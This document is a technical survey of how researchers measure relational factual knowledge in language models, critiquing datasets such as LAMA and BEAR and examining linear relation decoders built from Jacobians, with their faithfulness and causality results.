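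The datasets also contain templates, the sentences into which researchers insert each subject. LAMA and KAMEL have one English template per relation, but accuracy depends on the wording. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching for better prompts. Wiland and colleagues found that one BERT model's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when they replaced "The capital of X is Y" with a sentence about where the government has its seat. Countries such as the Netherlands, whose government sits outside the capital, are far too few to explain the drop. The Llama 2 models showed no such drop, so newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

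Templates also limit which relations a dataset can include. Models that continue a text can supply the object only if it comes at the end of the sentence, so *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) describes discarding every ParaRel template in which it came earlier. Since the templates are in English, the relations tend to be those that a short English sentence can express. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) concludes that LAMA's limitations, including its difficulty with longer answers, prevent its use for comparing very different languages. Translation would solve only part of the problem, because it would not add a relation such as *mother's brother* unless someone thought to include it.

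The last filter removes examples that the model gets wrong. Hernandez and colleagues evaluate their formulas only on facts that the model states correctly, and *A Glitch in the Matrix?* keeps only facts for which GPT2-XL gives the true answer the highest probability. A study of how a model recalls facts has to start with facts it can recall, but this makes the dataset different for each model. Hernandez and colleagues list 991 people with their fathers. GPT2-XL could name the father for about 109 of them, GPT-J for 206 and LLaMA-13B for 676. A comparison of how the three models represent *father* therefore also compares different sets of people. The filter also removes most of the evidence on relations that a model has only partly learned.

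### Answers that can be guessed

A dataset can also make a model appear to know a relation that it doesn't, if the questions contain their answers. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found in *E-BERT* that the subject's name contains the object in 12% of the LAMA triples they examined, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". The figure was 81% for the relation between products and manufacturers.

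People's names give subtler clues. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To remove such questions, Poerner and colleagues asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name suggested, and deleted the question if the right answer was among its top three guesses. The smaller BERT model's accuracy fell from 29.2% on the original questions to 22.3% after they removed questions whose answer was contained in the name, and to 20.2% after they also removed those whose answer BERT could guess from a person's name.

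The list of examples fits two relations. One links a person to their native language, and the other links a name to the language it sounds like. The two relations share most of their pairs, because people with Italian names often speak Italian, so a model that has learned only the second will score well on the first.

A model can even score well without using the subject. Petroni and colleagues reported that always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0% on the T-REx part of LAMA, only about ten points less than BERT-large. For the continent relation, for example, the answer is Antarctica in 72% of the examples, according to Wiland and colleagues.

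Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how much LAMA's uneven distribution of answers mattered. They built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but with each answer appearing equally often. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. On average, the five most common correct answers to a relation covered 48% of the examples in LAMA but only 8% in WIKI-UNI. The model's predictions stayed almost as concentrated as before, with its five most frequent predictions covering 58% of the examples in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI. Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, so that the model had to predict from the template alone. For more than half of the relations, these predictions correlated with the normal ones at above 0.6.

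This casts doubt on the better prompts that Jiang and colleagues found. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, the template "x used to work in y" scored 11% on LAMA, while "x was born in y" scored 40%. The second template describes the relation less accurately, but the answers it suggests happen to match the dataset's more closely. Some of the gain from better prompts may therefore come from luckier guesses rather than more complete recall.

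These experiments used BERT models that stored few facts by current standards. A recent model can recall most facts about well-known people, so it needs to guess less often. But if it scores 90% on LAMA, you can't tell from the score which answers it recalled and which it inferred from a name.

### Repairs

BEAR is the most thorough attempt to fix these faults. Wiland and colleagues write a full sentence for each possible answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu" and "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and count the fact as known if the model gives the correct sentence the highest probability. This allows answers of any length, and the same test works for models that fill in blanks and models that continue text. Each answer within a relation appears equally often, and each relation has three templates. Random guessing would score 4.7%, and the best of the 22 models they tested, Llama-2-13B,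 scored 66.9%.

These improvements made BEAR a more reliable measure of the relations it includes, but they also shortened the list. Wiland and colleagues began with KAMEL's 234 relations and kept 78 in the large version of BEAR and 60 in the standard one. They dropped a person's place of residence because it changes, an object's material because Wikidata's lists are incomplete, and *country* because its subjects range from ships to websites. They also left out every relation in which a subject can have several correct objects, so they removed the question about Germany's neighbours rather than improving its answer key. They acknowledge that BEAR does not test general commonsense knowledge and probably still favours things that are prominent on Wikipedia.

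WD-KNOWN, by contrast, aims to include as much as possible. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) drew a random sample of more than 3.9 million facts from Wikidata and concluded that biases in earlier datasets had led researchers to overestimate how well models could complete a knowledge base. Random sampling removes the preference for famous subjects, but not the imbalances in Wikidata. For example, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* that scholarly articles make up 38% of Wikidata.

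### An audit of the 47 relations

Much later work on the internals of models, including that of Christ and colleagues, depends on the list by Hernandez and colleagues. The counts in this table are theirs, and the percentages here and below are calculated from those counts.

| Category | Relations | Examples | Share of examples | Correct answers by GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 87% | 4,652 |
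| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 7% | 507 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 3% | 219 |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 2% | 96 |
| Total | 47 | 11,089 | | 5,474 |

Factual relations are just over half of the list but supply 87% of the examples. Six factual relations supply 51% of all examples: a person's mother, father, native language and position in a sport, and a landmark's country and continent. Another 22 relations have 50 examples or fewer each and together supply 6%. The relation between countries and capitals has 24 examples, although there are nearly 200 countries.

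The range of subjects is also narrow. Eleven relations begin with a named person, and these account for 51% of the examples. The two landmark relations add another 16%. No entry links a cause to its effect, a medicine to an illness or a chemical to its components. SemEval-2012 had included cause and effect a decade earlier.

GPT-J answered 49% of the examples correctly, or 51% excluding the eight examples per relation that apparently served as worked examples in the prompt and so were not tested. Its accuracy varied widely between relations. It named fewer than one in five of the mothers but got the continent right for about 85% of the landmarks. It nearly always gave the correct first letter of a word, but gave the correct last letter only about 12% of the time.

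Keeping only the examples that GPT-J got right makes the set still less varied. The two landmark relations and *native language* account for 24% of the full list but 38% of the examples GPT-J got right, while the share of *mother* and *father* falls from 18% to 7%. The relations that gain the most are among the easiest to guess. The landmark relations probably come from LAMA, by way of ParaRel and then CounterFact. Most of LAMA's answers about continents are Antarctica, and some of that imbalance probably survived. Poerner and colleagues' test for names that reveal the answer would have removed 58% of LAMA's questions about native languages.

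The unequal numbers of examples do little to distort the results that Hernandez and colleagues report relation by relation, since each relation counts once. But they make some of those results fragile. For the year in which a US president was elected, fewer than ten examples remain after filtering, so changing one answer moves the score by more than ten percentage points.

Differences in the number of examples per relation matter more when a study pools its examples. Wang and colleagues describe their 12 relations as balanced across the four categories, and they do include at least two from each. But of the 906 examples, 482 (53%) ask for the first or last letter of a word. Only 48 (5%) are factual, and all of these are about the capitals and languages of countries. Wang and colleagues define their main score as an average over examples, so their results about "relational" knowledge are in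 large part results about spelling. Their finding that one model withstands damage better than the other may well hold for facts too, but the pooled score is weak evidence for that.

### Availability bias

Even if the proportions were corrected, a more basic problem would remain, because every dataset discussed so far covers only what someone chose to ask about or record in a database. Hu and colleagues call this an availability bias, borrowing a term that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used in 1973 for people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For language models, it means that a test can reveal knowledge only on topics that its designer knew about and included. A model could have learned thousands of relations that appear in no dataset, and its score would be no higher.

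Adding more examples does not by itself fill gaps in the relations a dataset covers. Ghosh and colleagues put LAMA at about 50,000 facts and WD-KNOWN at 3.9 million, 78 times as many. Testing a model on the additional facts can show that it knows more about obscure people and places. But if those facts all use relations from Wikidata, the tests can't reveal a relation that Wikidata lacks.

The logic of this argument is hard to dispute, and Hu and colleagues' examples of art periods and hobbies show that the datasets miss something. Measuring how much they miss would require an estimate of everything a model knows. It is also unclear how many of the missing items are new relations. A person's hobby, for example, may be a relation that a human could easily name and add to a list. Knowledge that corresponds to no familiar relation would be a more serious gap, and harder to find. Hu and colleagues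 respond by repeatedly questioning the model about the things it names in its own answers, so that the topics come from the model.

### The defence of short lists

Most researchers who use the short lists are not trying to survey everything a model knows. Meng and colleagues state that they aimed to understand how a model recalls knowledge, not to extract as much of it as possible. A few well-chosen relations can be enough for that. If a simple formula reliably turns the representation of a country into the name of its capital, then the model represents at least one relation in a simple way, and results for other relations cannot change that. A short list can also disprove a general claim. Hernandez and colleagues needed only one failure, such as *company CEO*, to show that the simple account does not cover every relation.

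Some of the filters even help with this kind of question. If each subject has one correct object and the model is known to produce it, a failed formula can't be due to a disputed answer or a fact the model never learned. With a random sample of human knowledge, an experimenter would have to rule out these explanations case by case.

This defence does not extend to claims about how common a mechanism is. Hernandez and colleagues found robust linear formulas for 48% of their 47 relations, but that figure is not a reliable estimate for everything a model knows. Even a random sample of 47 relations would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction, and these relations were not chosen at random, so the true share could lie well outside that range. We can't say whether the figure is more likely to be too high or too low. Relations with a single answer suit a formula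 that produces a single answer, which could make the share too high. But the formulas did worst on relations whose objects are the names of people or companies, and the list includes several of these, so a different selection might have produced a higher share. Adding more relations of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting the selection.

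## Reading one relation from a model's internals

The 48% figure comes from tests of relation decoders. A relation decoder is a matrix plus an offset that predicts the object from the subject's hidden representation, and each relation needs its own. A good decoder for *plays the instrument* turns the vector for Miles Davis into "trumpet" and the vector for Carol Jantsch into "tuba", although it contains no list of musicians. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton used matrices to represent relations in 2001. Hernandez and colleagues later showed how to extract such matrices from a language model not designed to contain them.

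### Building a decoder

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Two of the vectors in GPT-J's computation matter here. One is $\mathbf{s}$, the hidden representation of "Davis", the subject's last token, after one of the middle layers. The other is $\mathbf{o}$, the vector at the end of the prompt after the last layer, which the model converts into the next word. Everything the model does in between amounts to a complicated function $F$:

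$$\mathbf{o} = F(\mathbf{s}, c)$$

Here $c$ is the context, meaning the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation.

The next step is to compute the Jacobian of $F$. This is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$th number in $\mathbf{o}$ changes when the $j$th number in $\mathbf{s}$ changes slightly and every other input stays the same. Both vectors have 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, so the table has about 16.8 million entries. The software used to train neural networks already computes derivatives like these, so this step requires no further training.

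With the Jacobian $W$ at one subject $\mathbf{s}_0$, we can approximate $F$ near that subject, just as a tangent approximates a curve near one point:

$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad \text{where } \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{o}_0 - W\mathbf{s}_0$$

Here $\mathbf{o}_0$ is the model's output vector for that one subject. The formula should fit well for Miles Davis, because any smooth function is approximately linear close to a given point. To describe the whole relation, roughly the same formula must also work for Carol Jantsch and every other musician. Hernandez and colleagues therefore computed $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ for eight subjects of the same relation and averaged them. Each prompt began with the other seven facts as completed examples, to indicate what kind of answer should follow.

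The averaged matrix turned out to underestimate how much $\mathbf{o}$ changes from one subject to another. The true change was about 2.5 times as large for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and their capitals. The likely reason is layer normalization, a step inside the model that rescales vectors, so that a longer input vector does not produce a proportionally longer output. To compensate, the decoder multiplies the matrix by a constant:

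$$\text{LRE}(\mathbf{s}) = \beta W \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

LRE stands for linear relational embedding, another name for a relation decoder. $W$ is the average Jacobian, $\mathbf{b}$ is the average offset, and $\beta$ is a single number for the whole model (2.25 for GPT-J). The model's own final step then converts the result into a word. The layer that $\mathbf{s}$ is taken from differs between relations, and Hernandez and colleagues chose it by trying many layers.

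The Jacobian method can estimate a matrix with 16.8 million entries from only eight examples because each prompt yields a complete matrix. Ordinary linear regression on eight pairs of subject and output vectors did worse, since eight pairs leave most of the matrix undetermined. The Jacobian method's scores levelled off after about five examples.

### A worked example

Suppose that vectors had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that the model answered "trumpet" when the first number in $\mathbf{o}$ was larger and "guitar" when the second was. We build a decoder from two musicians, with invented numbers. For Louis Armstrong, a trumpeter, the subject vector, output vector and Jacobian are

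$$\mathbf{s}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{o}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W_1$ by $\mathbf{s}_1$ gives $(5, 1)$, which leaves an offset of $(0, 1)$. For Jimi Hendrix, a guitarist, they are

$$\mathbf{s}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{o}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

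and the offset is $(-2, 3)$. Averaging the two matrices and the two offsets gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{b} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now we apply the decoder to Miles Davis, whose vector is $(2, 1)$. Without scaling, the result is $(3, 1) + (-1, 2) = (2, 3)$, so the decoder wrongly outputs "guitar". With $\beta = 2$, the result is $(6, 2) + (-1, 2) = (5, 4)$, and the decoder correctly outputs "trumpet".

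The offset is the same for every musician, and in this example it favours the guitar. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the part of the formula that depends on the subject. GPT-J's decoders show the same effect. On average, they matched the model's answers 17% of the time with $\beta = 0$ (the offset alone), 43% with $\beta = 1$ and 59% with $\beta = 2.25$.

### Two tests

Those percentages measure faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the decoder's top word matches the model's. Hernandez and colleagues left out the facts that GPT-J got wrong, so in their results the model's answer is also correct.

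The second test, for causality, is the edit that tries to make the model give Miles Davis the guitar of Cat Stevens. If $\mathbf{o}'$ is the output vector for Cat Stevens, running the decoder in reverse gives the change to the subject:

$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W^{-1}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o})$$

Suppose the model's output vector in the toy example is $(6, 4)$ for Miles Davis and $(4, 5)$ for Cat Stevens. The difference is $(-2, 1)$, and multiplying it by the inverse matrix gives $(-3, 1)$. Adding this to Miles Davis's vector changes it from $(2, 1)$ to $(-1, 2)$. The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction then is "guitar", and causality is the share of such edits that succeed.

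With 4,096 dimensions, the exact inverse works badly. Changing the subject's representation in some directions barely affects the output, so the inverse greatly amplifies any noise in those directions. Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse that ignores these weak directions, and searched for the best number of directions to keep for each relation.

To find out how well any edit at that position could do, they also replaced the whole vector for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens. For the relations they examined in detail, the decoder's edits did about as well as this full replacement at every layer. Both methods worked less well in later layers, probably because information about the original subject had already spread to other parts of the model. A failed edit is therefore weaker evidence against a decoder than a successful edit is for it.

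### The results on GPT-J

GPT-J is an old model, but its results are the baseline for all later work. Decoders recovered the object for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. Scores varied widely between relations.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| adjective to superlative | 93% | 97% |
| country to capital | 84% | 94% |
| athlete to sport | 78% | 90% |
| person to occupation | 41% | 55% |

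Rewording the prompt made little difference. Four ways of asking for a capital gave faithfulness between 84% and 87%.

Relations with faithful decoders also tended to have successful edits, with a correlation of 0.84. This is good evidence that the decoders describe something the model uses, but the choice of settings raised the correlation. Hernandez and colleagues chose $\beta$ to make the two measures agree as closely as possible, and the correlation is only 0.58 with $\beta = 1$. They also chose the layer and the approximate inverse that gave the best causality. When they chose both for the best faithfulness instead, the correlation fell to 0.74.

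Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, averaging 81% against 59%. Hernandez and colleagues take this to mean that a decoder can be good enough to steer an answer even when it cannot reproduce the model's whole calculation. That seems right, and it means the number of relations a decoder "works" for depends on the measure.

Faithfulness also depends on the choice of layer. For athletes and their sports, it was high from layer 7 to layer 17 and then dropped sharply. The drop disappeared when the prompt listed only names and sports, without the words "plays the sport of". A plausible explanation is that the late layers prepare the next word. After "Lionel Messi" the next word is normally "plays", so the vector for the name no longer needs to hold the sport in a readable form.

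The clearest failure was still *company CEO*, which stayed at or below 6% at every layer, although GPT-J gave 69 correct answers (or about 90, according to a table in the same paper). Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this and other relations whose objects are people or companies have too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so it may encode them across several.

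They repeated the tests on GPT2-XL and LLaMA-13B. The ranking of relations by faithfulness was similar between GPT-J and GPT2-XL (a rank correlation of 0.85), less similar between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B (0.71), and only moderately similar between GPT2-XL and LLaMA-13B (0.58). Whether a relation has a good decoder therefore depends partly on the relation and partly on the model.

### Word forms

The relation between an adjective and its superlative had one of the best decoders, and other relations between forms of a word also decode well. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) applied the same Jacobian method to BATS, the set of 40 analogy relations. On GPT-J, average faithfulness was 95% for 14 relations between word forms, such as a noun and its plural, and 61% for other kinds of relations.

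They then removed the offset and the scaling, leaving only the matrix. Faithfulness fell from 95% to 90% for word forms and from 61% to 40% for the other relations. In a separate test on Llama-7b, they compared plurals with the colours of things. On plurals in four languages, the matrix alone scored 56%, against 68% for the full decoder. On colours, the matrix alone scored 19% and adding only the offset to the subject's vector scored 45%, against 70% for the full decoder.

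Xia and Kalita conclude that multiplication and addition play different roles in different relations. But the result on colours may arise simply because the offset, which is the same for every subject, can favour common answers, and a few colours cover most objects. A decoder that relies on the offset may partly be guessing, much as BERT did on LAMA.

Xia and Kalita checked whether the decoder was just copying the subject for word forms, since "closed" contains "close". They found that it consistently ranked the correct form above the bare stem. They did not test causality, so their results show that these relations can be read from the model, but not that the model uses the same information.

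The difference between 95% and 61% shows how much the 48% depends on which relations are on the list. About 23 of the 47 passed. If Hernandez and colleagues had added 20 more relations between word forms, and all had passed, the share would have risen to 43 of 67, or 64%, with no change to GPT-J. Adding 20 relations like *company CEO* instead would have lowered it to 34% if all had failed.

### How often the facts appear in the training text

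The objects of *company CEO* are both numerous and rare, since most chief executives appear in far fewer texts than capital cities do. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether this rarity matters in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They used 25 of the factual relations from the list of 47 and three models whose training text is public: GPT-J and the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo. For OLMo, they searched about 2 trillion tokens and counted how often each subject appeared in the same stretch of text as its object. They also had copies of the OLMo models saved at eight points during training, so they could see how the decoders developed.

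The average number of times that a relation's subjects and objects appeared together correlated strongly with the causality of its decoder (0.82). The subject's frequency alone was a weaker predictor (0.66), as was the object's (0.59). Decoders almost always reached a causality of over 90% once joint appearances passed a threshold of about 1,000 for the larger OLMo, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo. It made no difference whether a relation passed the threshold early or late in training.

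The relation between stars and their constellations is well below the threshold. The average star in the list appears with its constellation only about 21 times in OLMo's training text. The larger OLMo still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the decoder's causality was only 44%. The model evidently recalls these facts in a way that a single linear formula doesn't capture, and Merullo and colleagues say that how it does so is an open question.

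Frequency is the best predictor of linearity found so far, but it has not been shown to cause it. Merullo and colleagues point out that testing this would require retraining a model with the frequencies changed, which is very expensive. Common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways. Countries, for example, are both much discussed and few in number. For eight commonsense relations, the correlation between frequency and causality was only 0.42, though counting joint appearances is a less accurate way to estimate how often text expresses such relations. The thresholds come from only three models, too few to establish how they change with model size.

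If frequency matters, the Jacobian method will work best on the best-documented relations, which are also the ones people are most likely to list. A relation might also have a good decoder in one model and none in another whose training data contained the same facts less often.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated the matrix and offset using only facts the model knew. Merullo and colleagues found that facts the model got wrong worked just as well, which makes decoders easier to build. The average Jacobian therefore seems to reflect how the model handles the relation in general more than what it knows about those eight subjects.

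Popovič and Färber offer two other explanations, based on Wikidata. Relations were harder to read linearly if they had many possible objects, or if several relations often linked the same two things. The second could matter because a model may store the relations between a pair in overlapping directions that a linear formula cannot separate. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Their classifier also had a different task from the one Hernandez and colleagues studied, since it identified which of 16 relations a sentence expressed instead of supplying the object. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 99% on *constellation* and 40% on *part of*. A sentence can make it obvious that the topic is constellations even if the star's constellation can't be read from its vector.

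High linearity may also make models more likely to invent answers. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations (2026)* compares 15 relations in four instruction-tuned models and finds that the models invented an answer, instead of declining to give one, more often for the more linear relations, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The suggested explanation is that a linear formula makes some object easy to produce for any subject, even one the model knows nothing about. This is only a correlation so far, but it is a reason not to treat a relation's linearity as a measure of how well the model knows it.

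### Trained formulas and newer models

The Jacobian method takes its formula from the model's computation. A researcher can instead collect many subjects with their answers and train a formula to predict the answer from the subject. Two studies from May 2026 did this, and both found linear structure in models much newer than GPT-J.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, began with a theoretical reason to expect it. They proved that a transformer with a single layer can store the answers to $R$ relations for $N$ subjects if each vector has

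$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 1$$

numbers. In their construction, a subject's vector is a stack of blocks, one for each relation, and each block encodes one answer. The rest of the network only has to select the right block. With 16 relations and 4,096 subjects the formula gives 1,153 numbers, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. Small models that they trained on random facts found still more compact solutions of the same kind, managing 16 relations with 128 numbers.

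When the vectors were somewhat too short, about 80% of the small models' mistakes were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as if a model asked for Miles Davis's instrument gave his birthplace. This would be expected if the answers shared space in the subject's vector. The researchers could also write a new set of facts into the subject vectors, and the rest of the network recalled many of them without retraining.

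They then looked for linear structure in five real models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Their data covered 42 relations about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a formula on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the rest. The formula predicts the fixed vector that the model's output step associates with the correct answer's first token, whereas Hernandez and colleagues' decoder predicts $\mathbf{o}$, the vector that the model computes for a particular prompt.

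At the best layer, the formulas ranked the correct token first for 58–66% of the facts about people, depending on the model, and for 33–46% of those about films. To check that these results were not due to their own data, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test in three models on facts from T-REx, the collection behind LAMA, keeping only facts that each model knew. The formulas got 53–55% right, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 14–18%. Scores still differed greatly between relations, with about 85% for the languages a person speaks but only 30–35% for place of birth in the two Llama models.

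These are strong results for formulas that must choose from a model's entire vocabulary, but part of the success may come from clues in the names. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried their formulas on the vectors before the first layer. These vectors contain only what the pieces of the name suggest, so a formula has to guess from the name. For people, the average score there was 0.44, compared with 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means that the correct token always ranked first and always ranking second would give 0.5. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is therefore better evidence of recall than the 0.69 alone.

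Ravfogel and colleagues intervened in their small models but not in the real ones, so for the real models they have shown only that the information is present. Their relations also do not include *company CEO*, so the results do not show whether a trained formula would succeed where the Jacobian failed.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods more directly in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. They tested four properties of whole sentences in Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B: the sentence's language, its tense, whether it is subjective and whether it is true. They trained a formula to take only the model's representation of the sentence, without the question, and reproduce the probabilities the model gave each possible answer when asked about the sentence.

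For Llama, the formula's answers agreed closely with the model's on all four properties. Scores ranged from 0.88 for subjectivity to 0.98 for language, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Jacobian method came close only on truth. For Gemma, the trained formula did well on tense and truth, less well on language (0.62), and poorly on subjectivity (0.50).

The Jacobian method can therefore miss linear structure, so its failures do not prove that a relation is non-linear. It is hard to judge from this experiment how often that happens. The trained formula learned from thousands of sentences, while the Jacobian method normally uses only a few examples and needed a different style of prompt that made the models favour certain answers. Each property also had only 2 to 20 possible answers, so success here is weak evidence about relations with thousands of possible objects.

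Subjectivity also shows why it matters whether a formula is judged against the model's answers or the correct ones. Llama scored slightly worse at recognising subjective sentences than always choosing the more common label would, but the formula still reproduced its answers well. By Hernandez and colleagues' definition, the formula is a faithful decoder, even though the answers it reproduces are often wrong.

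### Relations with several answers

In September 2026, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, returned to BATS. They extended each of its 40 relations to 100 subjects or more and tested three sources of word vectors: GloVe, which predates transformers, and the transformers RoBERTa and ModernBERT. They define a relation as linear if there are two matrices, $L$ and $R$, for which

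$$L\mathbf{e}_1 + R\mathbf{e}_2 = 0$$

whenever the words with vectors $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$ stand in the relation, and never otherwise. The error measures how far the best pair of matrices falls short of this.

The error was zero for all relations between word forms in all three sources. It averaged 0.45–0.47 for encyclopedic relations, such as countries and their languages, and 0.81–0.92 for relations of meaning, such as parts and wholes. Xia and Kalita found the same order, but here the measure itself produces much of the difference.

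Relations between word forms have roughly one answer per subject. About 100 such pairs are few compared with the 600 numbers in a pair of GloVe vectors, so some choice of matrices nearly always fits every pair perfectly, even if the words are paired at random. Testing the matrices on new pairs would reveal this overfitting, but the study scores them on the pairs used to find them.

When subjects share answers, the opposite happens. Suppose that a list of colours pairs grass with green and apples with both green and red. If we write each pair as one long vector, then

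$$(\text{grass}, \text{red}) = (\text{grass}, \text{green}) + (\text{apple}, \text{red}) - (\text{apple}, \text{green})$$

Matrices that give zero for the three true pairs on the right must also give zero for the false pair red grass. No choice of word vectors avoids this, so the error is above zero for any model. The part–whole relation, where many things share parts, had an error above 1 in all three sources.

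Whether the error is zero thus depends mainly on how many answers each subject has. The Jacobian method has a related limitation. Its decoder returns one vector for each subject, and the faithfulness test checks only the top word, so a decoder that finds one of a country's languages is not scored on the others.

### Separating the relations from the measures

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they did not measure the same thing.

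| Study | Relations | Source of the formula | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | 47 of mixed kinds | Jacobian, 8 examples | same answer as the model | 59% on average |
| Xia and Kalita | 38 from BATS | Jacobian, 8 examples | same answer as the model | 95% for word forms, 61% for others |
| Merullo and colleagues | 25 factual | Jacobian, 8 examples | an edit changes the answer | over 90% above a frequency threshold |
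| Ravfogel and colleagues | 42 factual | training on 80% of subjects | the true answer | 33–66%, by model and topic |
| Valer and colleagues | 4 properties of sentences | training on thousands of sentences | same answer as the model | agreement of 0.50–0.98 |
| Nedumpozhimana and colleagues | 40 from BATS | best fit to all pairs | zero for related pairs only | no error for word forms, 0.45–0.92 for others |

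Some of the differences clearly come from the relations themselves. Xia and Kalita used one model and one method, so neither can explain the gap between word forms and the other relations. The same is true of the gap between superlatives and chief executives in GPT-J. Trained formulas do not remove such gaps, since Ravfogel and colleagues used them and still found one between languages and birthplaces.

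Other differences come from the measure. Valer and colleagues tested the same sentences and models with two methods and got different answers about which properties were linear, though unequal amounts of data and different prompts account for some of the disagreement. Counting successful edits instead of matching answers raises Hernandez and colleagues' average from 59% to 81%. The zero errors in the extended BATS study are the most extreme case, because almost any set of one-to-one pairs would have produced them.

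Comparing Hernandez and colleagues' results with those of Ravfogel and colleagues doesn't show whether newer models are more or less linear, because the two studies differ in their models, relations, amounts of data, targets and definitions of success. To find out, someone would have to run both methods on the same relations in the same models, including *company CEO* and others that failed in GPT-J, and then edit the representations to see whether the models use the information the formulas extract.

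## Whether decoders capture relations or broader properties

A decoder that turns the vector for Osaka into "Japan" may have captured the relation *city in country*, or it may produce whatever country is associated with the subject. In the second case, it should also turn the vector for sushi into "Japan". Most studies can't distinguish these possibilities because they apply each decoder only to subjects of its own relation. Christ and colleagues built decoders for a collection of relations and tested each one on the subjects of all the other relations.

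They worked mainly with GPT-J and repeated the main test on GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model of similar design, and on Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a decoder as successful if its first token matched the true object, whereas Hernandez and colleagues compared it with the model's own answer.

### Trying each decoder on every relation

The method is called cross-evaluation. Take three relations with ten test subjects each, and apply all three decoders to all thirty subjects. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

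| Decoder built for | Cities | Foods | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *city in country* | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| *food from country* | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| *adjective antonym* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The 0.6 in the first row means that the decoder built from cities gave the right country for six of the ten foods. In general, the entry in row $j$ and column $l$ is

$$F_{j,l} = \text{faithfulness of decoder } j \text{ on the subjects of relation } l$$

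The diagonal shows each decoder's score on its own relation. High scores off the diagonal mean that one decoder can stand in for another. The four high scores in the upper left show that the two country decoders are nearly interchangeable, while the antonym decoder is not interchangeable with any other. The matrix need not be symmetric. In this example, the food decoder does slightly better on cities than the city decoder does on foods.

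Cross-evaluation, which tests each decoder on every relation, gives 2,209 scores for the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues. Most decoders did best on their own relation and scored low on most others, but several scores on other relations exceeded 0.7. Some of these overlaps were unsurprising, such as those among the relations that link occupations, university degrees and character traits to the genders people associate with them. Others had little to do with meaning. For example, the decoder for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

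### A larger set with deliberate overlaps

To study such overlaps, Christ and colleagues extended the list with relations likely to share a property, but their figures for the extended dataset don't add up. They report 43 new relations and a total of 79, but the original list had 47, which would make the total 90. Their table of relations has 80 rows, 34 of them new and 46 from the original list (the missing one links a first name to a gender). The main findings don't depend on the exact number, but the new part of the dataset is smaller than stated.

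Some of the new relations also have very few examples. *Color mixing with blue* has six and *complementary colors* has eight. The Jacobian method normally uses at least that many to build a decoder, which would leave none for testing.

The cross-evaluation confirmed most of the expected groups. The last column of this table is not in the paper; it follows from the kinds of answers each group has.

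| Expected group | Examples | Result | Shared set of answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | a landmark's country, a language's country | one block | yes |
| Year | year of a coronation, year a war ended | one block | partly |
| Antonym | opposites of adjectives, opposites of nouns | one block | no |
| Identity | a theorem's mathematician, a chip's manufacturer | one block | no |
| Gender | gender of an occupation, gender of an athlete | two blocks | yes |
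| Age | an animal's young, a person's age at death | no block | no |

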